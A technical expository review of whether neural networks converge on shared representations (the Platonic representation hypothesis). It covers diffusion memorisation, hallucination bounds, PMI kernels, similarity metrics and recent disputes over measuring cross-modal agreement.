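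Whether a network memorises its training images also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, so at around 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A larger set therefore leaves more time to stop training while the images are both good and new. The delay still grew with the size of the set when every step used all the images, so it was not simply a result of the network seeing each image less often in a larger set.

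Bonnaire and colleagues expect that above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network, the network will not memorise them however long training lasts, because it lacks the capacity. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (2026) mathematically separates the effects of limited capacity and early stopping for a simplified network. The error from limited capacity remains after unlimited training, while the error from stopping early eventually disappears with more training.

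### Does agreement show that the distribution is right?

Two networks can agree because they have both learned the true distribution or because they share a bias. Suppose that two models of the coin can only give heads a probability of 0.5 or 0.6. After enough tosses, both will end up at 0.6, even if they were trained on entirely different tosses, and both will be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as independence from the particular training set, and acknowledge that a network can generalise in this sense and still be biased. They treat the quality of the images as evidence, though not proof, that the bias is small.

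They measured the bias on artificial images for which they knew, at least approximately, what the best denoiser would do. On images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, the networks came close to the best possible performance. The networks did worse on images of a single disk that varied only in its horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. An ideal denoiser would keep only those five kinds of variation when there is little noise. The networks also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, and fell further short of the ideal as the noise decreased.

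In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, and the networks performed much worse. Because the shuffle is one-to-one, it loses no information, and the shuffled faces have the same joint distribution as the originals, with the pixels in different places. The two sets of images are equivalent in Huh and colleagues' mathematics because it concerns what an ideal learner would converge to. A real network with limited data learns better when neighbouring pixels in the image are also neighbours in the scene.

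However, the wave-like bias may not explain why networks agree. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds more evidence of the bias in convolutional networks, but reports that transformers do not appear to have it. Yet Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that the two kinds of network produce similar images from the same noise, even when trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces.

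Wang and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, which is that two large random halves of a collection have nearly the same average image and covariance, which records how the brightness of each pair of pixels varies together. They calculated what a linear denoiser would generate using only these statistics, and its images resembled those of the deep networks. When they divided the photographs so that the two halves had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less.

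This experiment suggests that the networks agree partly because they have learned real properties of the data. But many distributions share the same mean and covariance, including some that produce only blurred faces, so agreement on these properties doesn't show that the finer details are right. With 3,000 training images, the generated faces varied too little and looked too much like the average face. This bias disappeared at about 30,000 images. The linear theory is incomplete, because deep networks trained on different halves of the data disagreed much more than it predicts.

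*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the problem using artificial sequences of symbols, for which the exact answer is known. It reports that models are already biased towards their training data when training is stopped early, at the point where they seem to generalise best. A network can therefore produce new examples without having learned the correct distribution.

Even if networks trained on separate halves of a photograph collection agreed perfectly, their agreement would be evidence only about the data distribution, because both halves share the collection's quirks. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable for the largest models, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

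### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Huh and colleagues suggest that if larger models are converging on an accurate model of reality, they should hallucinate (make false statements) less, provided that their training data is diverse enough and loses little information about the world. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that even error-free data may not be enough to prevent hallucination.

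Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Suppose that a model trains on 10,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and that 2,000 of these concern people who appear only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that uses the share of statements whose fact appears only once, here 20%, to estimate how often the next statement will contain a new fact. A calibrated model must match this rate, so about 20% of the birthdays it states must be ones that weren't in its training data. It can only guess these dates, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so nearly 20% of its statements will be false.

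The model could avoid false statements by repeating only the birthdays it has seen, but then it would no longer be calibrated, because it would give those birthdays a total probability of 100% when they make up only 80% of new text. The true data distribution contains no false statements in this example, so a model with a KL divergence of zero would make none. The falsehoods arise because a finite training set doesn't determine that distribution.

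The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text does no better on such facts. More text helps if it repeats the facts that appeared only once, but not if it also adds many new people who appear once. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic facts, such as those of arithmetic. Huh and colleagues' suggestion may well be right for both kinds of fact.

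Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test contains valid statements and errors in equal numbers, and the model accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold. They prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judgement error − |V|/|E| − δ

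where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For a person's birthday, |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements in such a test, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. This covers errors from any cause, including patterns that the model is too weak to represent.

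Neither result makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that a model that answered only a fixed list of questions and responded "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. They argue that current models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for declining, so a guess can only improve the score. But a model that declines whenever it is unsure makes fewer false statements by moving away from the distribution of its training text, where people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday.

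## What would a representation of the world's distribution look like?

Unlike a language model's outputs, the vectors inside a network are not probabilities, so it isn't obvious how they could represent a distribution. Huh and colleagues work out one way for an idealised world, where the inner product of two events' vectors equals, up to a constant, the events' pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often the two events occur together than by chance.

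### Which events occur together

The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. Two events occur together if they fall within a fixed time window of length T, so the probability of finding events a and b together is

P(a, b) ∝ Σ P(zₜ = a, zₜ′ = b), summed over all t and t′ with |t − t′| ≤ T

Suppose there are only three events, sun, beach and snow, with the following probabilities. Each mixed pair appears twice, once in each order, and the nine entries add up to 1.

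| | Sun | Beach | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Beach | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

If the events in a pair were unrelated, sun followed by snow would make up 0.32 × 0.36, or 11.5%, of the pairs. It actually makes up 2%, so its PMI is ln(0.02 / 0.115), or −1.75 nats. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table.

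| PMI | Sun | Beach | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.67 | −0.02 | −1.75 |
| Beach | −0.02 | 0.67 | −1.75 |
| Snow | −1.75 | −1.75 | 0.90 |

Sun and beach occur together about as often as chance would predict, while snow rarely occurs near either of them.

### From guessing pairs to PMI

The contrastive learner estimates the odds that a pair is positive, meaning here that it comes from the first table. Suppose half of the pairs are positive. Sun with sun makes up 20% of the positive pairs but only 10.24% of the negative ones, which combine events at random, so the odds are 1.95 to 1. The learner's average log loss is lowest when it gives exactly these odds. Since it uses the inner product as its estimate of the log odds, the inner product of sun with itself should be ln 1.95, or 0.67, which is the PMI.

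More generally, if a share q of the training pairs is positive, the best possible inner product is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ln [q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))] = PMI(a, b) + ln [q / (1 − q)]

The last term is the same for every pair, so the kernel is the PMI table plus a constant.

Another common method, InfoNCE, trains the learner to pick an event's true partner from several candidates. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the answer, so the best scores are the PMI plus an offset that could depend on the event. But both the inner product and the PMI stay the same when the two events in a pair are swapped, so the offset must be the same for all events, and the kernel again equals the PMI plus a constant.

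### Can vectors produce these numbers?

The size of an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Without a constant, the sun vector in the example would have a length of √0.67 and the snow vector √0.90, so their inner product could not be lower than −0.78. Their PMI is −1.75, so no such vectors exist.

The constant solves the problem. With 0.587 added to every entry of the PMI table, these vectors reproduce it exactly, apart from rounding:

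- sun: (−0.954, 0.589)
- beach: (−0.954, −0.589)
- snow: (1.221, 0)

For example, the inner product of sun and snow is −1.165, and subtracting the constant 0.587 gives −1.75. A learner of the first kind has this constant when about 64% of its training pairs are positive. The first coordinate separates snow from sun and beach, and the second separates sun from beach.

These vectors also determine the original probabilities. Let K be the kernel and C the constant. Since each row of the first table adds up to that event's total, the sum of P(b) × e^(K(a, b)) over all events b must equal e^C for every event a. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which gives four equations for four unknowns. The solution is probabilities of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, with C = 0.587. These numbers and the kernel are enough to rebuild the whole table of pairs.

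In their appendix, Huh and colleagues give a condition under which exact vectors exist. Let N be the number of events, and let the PMI between different events range from ln ρ to ln ρ + δ, with none above zero. Then it is enough that every event z satisfies

P(z | z) / P(z) ≥ e^(Nδ) ρ

The left-hand side is how many times more often than chance an event occurs near itself. In the example, the condition requires a factor of 30.9, but the actual factors are only 1.95 for sun and beach and 2.47 for snow. Exact vectors still exist, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also hard to meet, because the right-hand side grows exponentially with the number of events unless the differences in PMI shrink as events are added. It also excludes any world in which two different events occur near each other more often than chance, as rain and umbrellas do.

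In some worlds, no vectors have inner products that match the PMI exactly. Suppose a lighthouse alternates between light and dark every second, and the window covers each second and its two neighbours. Two-thirds of the pairs then combine light with dark, which gives a PMI of 0.29 for light with dark and −0.41 for each with itself. Adding a constant to all these values doesn't help, because the inner product of two vectors can't be larger than both vectors' inner products with themselves. Huh and colleagues point out that networks could still converge without an exact fit.

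### Why photographs and captions give the same kernel

When observation is one-to-one, replacing the events in the table with photographs changes only the labels of the rows and columns, and so does replacing them with captions. All three tables have the same PMI values. If f is a vision model trained on the photographs and g a language model trained on the captions, then

PMI(a, b) = ⟨f(photo a), f(photo b)⟩ − C₁ = ⟨g(caption a), g(caption b)⟩ − C₂

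The two kernels are therefore the same up to a constant, even though neither model was trained on the other's data. The kernels contain only relations between events, so swapping the names "sun" and "beach" in this example would not change them.

The argument also requires photographs and captions to form the same pairs. Neighbouring sentences in a text are the closest equivalent to neighbouring frames of film, but a writer can describe a snowstorm in one sentence and a summer holiday in the next.

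Selective reporting also changes how often events are paired in the texts. Suppose writers report snow every time but leave out half of the sun and beach events, at random and independently for the two events in a pair. Every word still has one clear meaning, but the PMI of sun with sun in the texts is 1.26 instead of 0.67. The texts would therefore give a different kernel from a complete set of photographs.

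### When captions leave something out

Now suppose writers report everything but use the word "seaside" for both sun and beach. Seaside with seaside makes up 60% of the pairs in the captions (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10), compared with 41% by chance, so its PMI is 0.38. Seaside with snow makes up 4% in each order, compared with 23% by chance, so its PMI is still −1.75.

| Pair of events | PMI from photographs | PMI from captions |
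|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Sun, beach | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Sun, snow | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| Snow, snow | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The coarse contrast between seaside and snow remains, but the contrast between sun and beach disappears. The figure for snow stayed at −1.75 because sun and beach were equally rare near snow. Otherwise, the caption figure would have fallen between their two separate figures.

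For cases like this, Huh and colleagues conjecture that agreement between two models is limited by the information their records share and by each model's capacity. In the example, the captions convey 0.94 of the events' 1.58 bits of entropy. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice, but in their own test, models agreed more when the captions were more detailed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that many-to-many matches between images and texts lower the usual score.

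### Pairs are not the whole distribution

A table of pairs can leave out much of a joint distribution even when nothing is lost in observation. Suppose one set of three fair coins is tossed independently. In a second set, the first two coins are fair and independent, but the third shows heads exactly when the first two differ, a rule called exclusive-or in logic. Both sets have the same table of pairs, although their joint distributions differ.

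| | Three independent coins | Third coin follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any two coins | Each of the 4 combinations has probability 1/4 | Each of the 4 combinations has probability 1/4 |
| All three coins | Each of the 8 combinations has probability 1/8 | 4 combinations have probability 1/4, the other 4 never occur |

The PMI between any two different coins is zero in both cases, so PMI can't distinguish the cases. In the second case, though, the first two coins determine the third, so a model that assumed independence would have a KL divergence of one bit per toss of the three coins. Many staircases have a lamp that works by the same rule, with a switch at each end. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the positions of both determine it.

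Treating each combination of all three coins as a single event would avoid the problem, because the kernel would then reflect how often each combination occurs. But the number of events doubles with each added coin, so 30 coins would need more than a billion events.

The kernel also loses the order of events, because the window treats earlier and later neighbours alike. A film played backwards has the same PMI table as the original, although thunder now comes before lightning. Huh and colleagues therefore claim only that the kernel represents certain pairwise statistics of P(Z). Not everything a network computes is limited to pairwise statistics. A language model's outputs can capture the rule for the three coins, because the model predicts the third coin from a context that contains the first two.

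### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the pixels in each pair at most four apart. They sorted the pixel colours into a grid, counted how often each pair of colours occurred together, and calculated the pair's PMI. They then placed the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a higher PMI were closer together. To do this, they used multidimensional scaling, which looks for points whose distances match a given table.

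For the words, the researchers followed an earlier experiment by Abdou and colleagues, putting 20 colour words into sentences such as "This color is red" and measuring the distances between the sentences' vectors in two language models. The models were RoBERTa, which learns by predicting hidden words, and SimCSE, a contrastive model built on RoBERTa. The researchers laid out these distances in three dimensions too, then rotated, scaled and, where necessary, flipped each layout to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people.

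All the layouts roughly resembled the human one, with related colours near each other. However, Huh and colleagues give no score for the match, so readers have to judge it from the pictures. Nearby pixels often belong to the same surface and differ only slightly in shade, so similar colours should have a high PMI.

The study also tests the proof only indirectly. For images, it uses a table of counts rather than a trained network. For language, it uses RoBERTa, which is not a contrastive learner, and SimCSE, whose positive pairs are two noisy encodings of the same sentence rather than descriptions of neighbouring events. Still, the result suggests that people's descriptions and the pixels of photographs contain some of the same information about which colours are alike.

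### Do other training methods lead to the same place?

Balestriero and LeCun prove convergence for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give the two members of a positive pair similar vectors, under a constraint that prevents them from giving every input the same vector. The proof is complete for the version whose constraint requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance one.

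If each record identifies its event, and photographs and captions form the same positive pairs, then the photograph and caption networks have the same training problem with different labels, so any solution for one also solves the other. If the solution is unique up to rotation, the two networks must agree up to rotation, whether or not their vectors fit a PMI table.

JEPAs don't arrive at the PMI kernel, though. In the example, a JEPA with two coordinates learns these vectors:

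- sun: (−0.75, 1.25)
- beach: (−0.75, −1.25)
- snow: (1.33, 0)

The coordinates mean the same as before, but the constraint gives them equal variance, which stretches the difference between sun and beach. Sun is now slightly closer to snow (2.43) than to beach (2.50). In the PMI vectors, it was almost twice as far from snow (2.25) as from beach (1.18). So a photograph model and a caption model would match if both were JEPAs or both were contrastive learners of the kind Huh and colleagues analyse, but not if there was one of each.

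Even two contrastive methods can fit different quantities. The spectral contrastive loss fits the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)), while InfoNCE fits its logarithm. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simplified world, with enough data, the two methods agree on which distances are larger but not on how large they are. In simulations of this world, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full order of distances among eight inputs when trained on up to 270 million examples, but 94 pairs did when trained on 17 billion. The predicted agreement did not appear in real image networks trained on 500,000 images, where all 64 pairs disagreed even about which inputs were nearest neighbours.

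#### Noise and mismatched pairs

Balestriero and LeCun also relax the assumption that each event has only one record. They allow many captions of the same scene that differ in details such as wording, as long as each caption identifies its scene. What a network learns then depends on where its positive pairs come from. An ideal JEPA trained on pairs of captions by different people ignores the wording, because those captions share only the scene, whereas two fragments of one caption also share the writer's style.

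Suppose two fragments agree on seaside versus snow with a correlation of 0.83, on style with 0.5, and on sun versus beach with 0.31. A network with two coordinates will use its second coordinate for style, and no rotation can match that coordinate to anything in a vision model. If the positive pairs in two modalities relate partly different events, another theorem limits how far the representations can differ. The limit is looser when the patterns a network keeps are only slightly stronger than those it discards.

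To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks of the same size on the captions of 29,000 photographs, each with five captions, and compared them with a separately trained image network. The table's first score is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that the text and image networks shared, where chance is 1%. The second is an estimate of how much of the text network's main directions depends on the scene rather than the wording.

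| Training of the text network | Shared neighbours | Explained by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of different captions of one photograph | 6.2% | 80% |
| Fragments of one caption | 4.7% | 66% |
| Next-token prediction | 4.2% | 61% |

The three results fall in the predicted order, but agreement was low in all of them, and the image network learned from crops of single photographs, which share lighting and viewpoint. Using video clips let Balestriero and LeCun vary the image network's training data as well. Agreement was highest, at 6.7%, when the image network learned from different frames of a clip and the text network from different captions. It was lowest, at 3.9%, when each learned from parts of a single frame or caption.

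The advantage persisted at a larger scale. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, shared 18.4% of its neighbours with the vision model DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times the size, shared 15.4%. But two of the three descriptions of each image came from a captioning program that had learned from images paired with text. In a separate comparison, replacing these descriptions with paraphrases made from text alone reduced the score from 10.7% to 6.0%.

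#### Next-token prediction

Neither proof covers next-token prediction. Balestriero and LeCun show that at the optimum, the inner product of a context's vector and a token's vector equals the log probability of that token in that context, plus an offset that depends on the context. This resembles the PMI result, but each pair is a text and its continuation, so the two share the writer's style as well as the subject.

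This optimum doesn't fix the kernel either. Multiplying the first coordinate of every context vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by ten leaves all the predictions the same but changes the similarities between contexts. If language models tend towards one particular kernel, the cause must therefore be something other than the predictions, such as how the networks are built and trained.

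## Are the representations of different networks converging?

Only measurement can show whether real networks have similar kernels, because a language model's predictions don't determine its kernel and the proofs for other learners assume an idealised world. The hypothesis also requires kernels to become more similar as networks improve, since two networks could have somewhat similar kernels without converging.

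### How to score agreement

Huh and colleagues mainly used the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each input, it takes the k inputs with the closest vectors in each network and counts how many the two lists share. Suppose k is 2, and an input's neighbours are A and B in one network but B and C in the other. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so the input scores 0.5. The networks' score is the average over all n inputs:

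score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Here N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the neighbours of input i in the two networks. When a vision model is compared with a language model, input i is a photograph for the vision model and its caption for the language model. Two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole kernels. It first subtracts the network's average vector from each of its vectors. If K and L are the two kernels after this step, then

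CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. Large entries count most, so it mainly reflects the few directions in which the inputs differ most.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each of two networks and correlates the two rankings. Unlike CKA, it gives small differences in distance as much influence as large ones if they change the ranking equally.

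These scores can differ widely for the same two networks. Suppose each network represents six inputs by a single number.

| | Apple | Orange | Pear | Car | Van | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Second network | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

Both networks separate fruit from vehicles, but they arrange the inputs within each group differently. The apple is closest to the orange in the first network and to the pear in the second, and no input has the same closest neighbour in both.

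| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Neighbour score, k = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour score, k = 2 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.97 |
| RSA | 0.73 |

With k = 2, each input's neighbours are simply the other two members of its group, so the networks agree perfectly.

### The measurements of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset, with k = 10. They also tested the models on 19 classification tasks and counted a model as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than models that solved few.

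Seventeen of these models were vision transformers and the other 61 were convolutional networks, most of them small and many trained on synthetic images. Some of the similarity among the strong models may therefore come from shared designs or training data rather than from skill.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, again with k = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted web text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Similarity was higher for CLIP vision models, which learn from images paired with captions, but it fell when these models were further trained on image classification.

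The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that level, an image and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

They had also tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between a network's representations of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related score, the trend was clearer with fewer neighbours. Comparing nearest neighbours is a reasonable way to look for partial agreement, but it doesn't test their full mathematical prediction that the two kernels match for every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones.

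Huh and colleagues also tested whether short captions lower the score. They took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise each description at several lengths. Longer summaries gave higher scores, so some of the gap in the main experiment probably exists because the Wikipedia captions leave out information.

### Do larger networks score higher by chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

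One is width, the number of entries in each vector. In a space with many dimensions, a limited sample of unrelated vectors will show some accidental agreement. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA for randomly paired inputs as

√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.01 if both networks use 10 dimensions and 0.20 if both use 200. The neighbour score has no such problem, because its chance level is 0.01 for k = 10 at any width.

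The other reason is that Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. More pairs tend to give a higher maximum, just as a single roll of a die averages 3.5 but the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recalculate the highest score, and repeat this many times. The result is the range of scores that chance alone would produce. If s is the real score and c is the threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

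(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. On unrelated random vectors, the corrected scores stayed at zero. When the researchers added a shared signal to the vectors, the method still detected it.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' skill. Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of vectors can fit another after a rotation.

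| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues also found that models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". They say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with identical kernels must have the same neighbours, but networks can also share neighbours when their kernels differ.

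The main result of 2024 still holds after this correction because it was based on nearest neighbours, not CKA. The trend in CKA became much weaker but remained positive, with a correlation of 0.45.

#### A dispute about the correction

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold c depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that agree best. Suppose a small language model has a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20. After the correction, the small model scores 0.22 and the large one 0.20, which reverses their order.

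They tested this on four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After the correction, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that whether whole kernels converge remains an open question.

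Their evidence has limits too. Two of the families included only three sizes of model, and the trends depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors, even for the neighbour score, which is robust to width and depth. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large entries before measuring distances. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend with this cap was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. Without the cap, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models agreed less with vision models on both measures.

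### Shared neighbours or shared distances?

Shi and colleagues order the competing criteria by strength. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on which distances are larger. If they agree on that, they rank every input's neighbours in the same order, and so have the same k nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse. The idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' mathematics meet the strongest criterion, but the experimental evidence concerns one of the weakest.

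*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing the neighbour score with CKA changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

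For the three fruits and three vehicles, the first network's tree links apple to orange, orange to pear, pear to car, car to van, and van to truck. The second network's tree has two of these five links, orange to pear and van to truck, so the overlap is 0.4.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance or length differed between the networks. In one version, a 10% difference reduced the weight to 0.39.

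| Difference in length that reduces the weight to about 0.4 | Neighbour score that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 35% |
| 1% | 6% | 6% |

Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores. More importantly, the stricter the rules were, the less the scores rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern when comparing text with video.

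The global half of this conclusion is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. Tree overlap therefore largely measures the same thing as the neighbour score with k = 1. In over 90% of cases, the models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

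The mismatch in distances might be harmless if one network only stretched the distances of the other, because their order would stay the same. Two contrastive methods differ in this way in theory. Shi and colleagues looked for such a stretch between real vision and language models, but allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The models' distances therefore differ in order as well as size.

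*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a closer match for a different kind of vector. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word when added to the model's internal state. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's word vectors onto another's, including those for words not used in the fitting. Because a rotation preserves distances, the two models have approximately the same distances between word vectors, not just the same nearest neighbours.

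The vectors also had the expected effect across models. Adding a rotated word vector from a text-only model to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image changed which object the second model reported in that part. But this result doesn't show whether models agree on differences finer than those between words, such as the differences between two photographs of cars.

### What happens with millions of inputs?

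Among 1,024 images from all over Wikipedia, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours may be the same few vehicles in both a vision model and a language model. With millions of images, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it can be a caption about the same make of car.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested how much this matters. They kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. The table shows the scores for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

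| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Agreement fell much less between networks of the same modality. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million items. Large collections therefore do not prevent agreement, and the fall across modalities reflects a difference between vision and language models.

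A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues consider this irrelevant, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. A score far above chance shows that two networks have something in common, but not that they are approaching the same representation.

The score stayed stable when k grew with the collection, at 1% of the items, which is about the same share as the original experiment's 10 neighbours out of 1,024. Among 15 million items, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include many kinds of car. Using that many neighbours is like using k = 2 for the fruits and vehicles, where the networks agree on the groups but not on the arrangement within them.

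The advantage of stronger language models depended on k in the same way. In the million-item collection, it disappeared when k was 10 and returned when k was 10,000. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported is therefore real, but it concerns broad groups of items.

Koepke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 for the score they call local. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction and the "global" agreement that largely disappeared are two measurements of the same coarse overlap.

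Shi and colleagues repeated the test on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs and estimated how fast the score falls as the set grows and k stays fixed. The figures below follow from their typical rates of decline.

| Networks compared | Fall in the score when the collection doubles |
|---|---|
| Same language model, trained from different random starting values | 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
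| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated networks | 50% |

They attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues explain it in much the same way, so the two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Networks of different modalities agree on rough similarities but much less on close ones, and networks of the same modality agree more on both.

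Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared text with video and with sound instead of photographs, using collections of up to 100,000 items. The score fell as the collection grew when k was small and fixed, but stayed stable when k was 1% of the collection. Stronger language models scored slightly higher against the video model, but no higher against the sound model.

### Do newer language models continue the trend?

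If networks are converging, language models released since 2024 should agree with vision models more than their predecessors did. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a straight line relating performance on a benchmark to agreement with DINOv2 for the models from the 2024 study, then checked how well it predicted the newer models.

They report the result as R². A value of 1 means the line predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing the newer models' average for each one, and a negative value means it does worse.

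| Measure of language skill | R² for newer models |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.30 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.49 |
| Four tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic | −1.75 to −0.58 |

On the four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer language models scored higher, but their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. Koepke and colleagues found the same when they left out models with extra training after pretraining, and when they used larger or smaller versions of DINOv2. But they did not test newer language models with newer kinds of vision model, and agreement might continue to rise if both improved.

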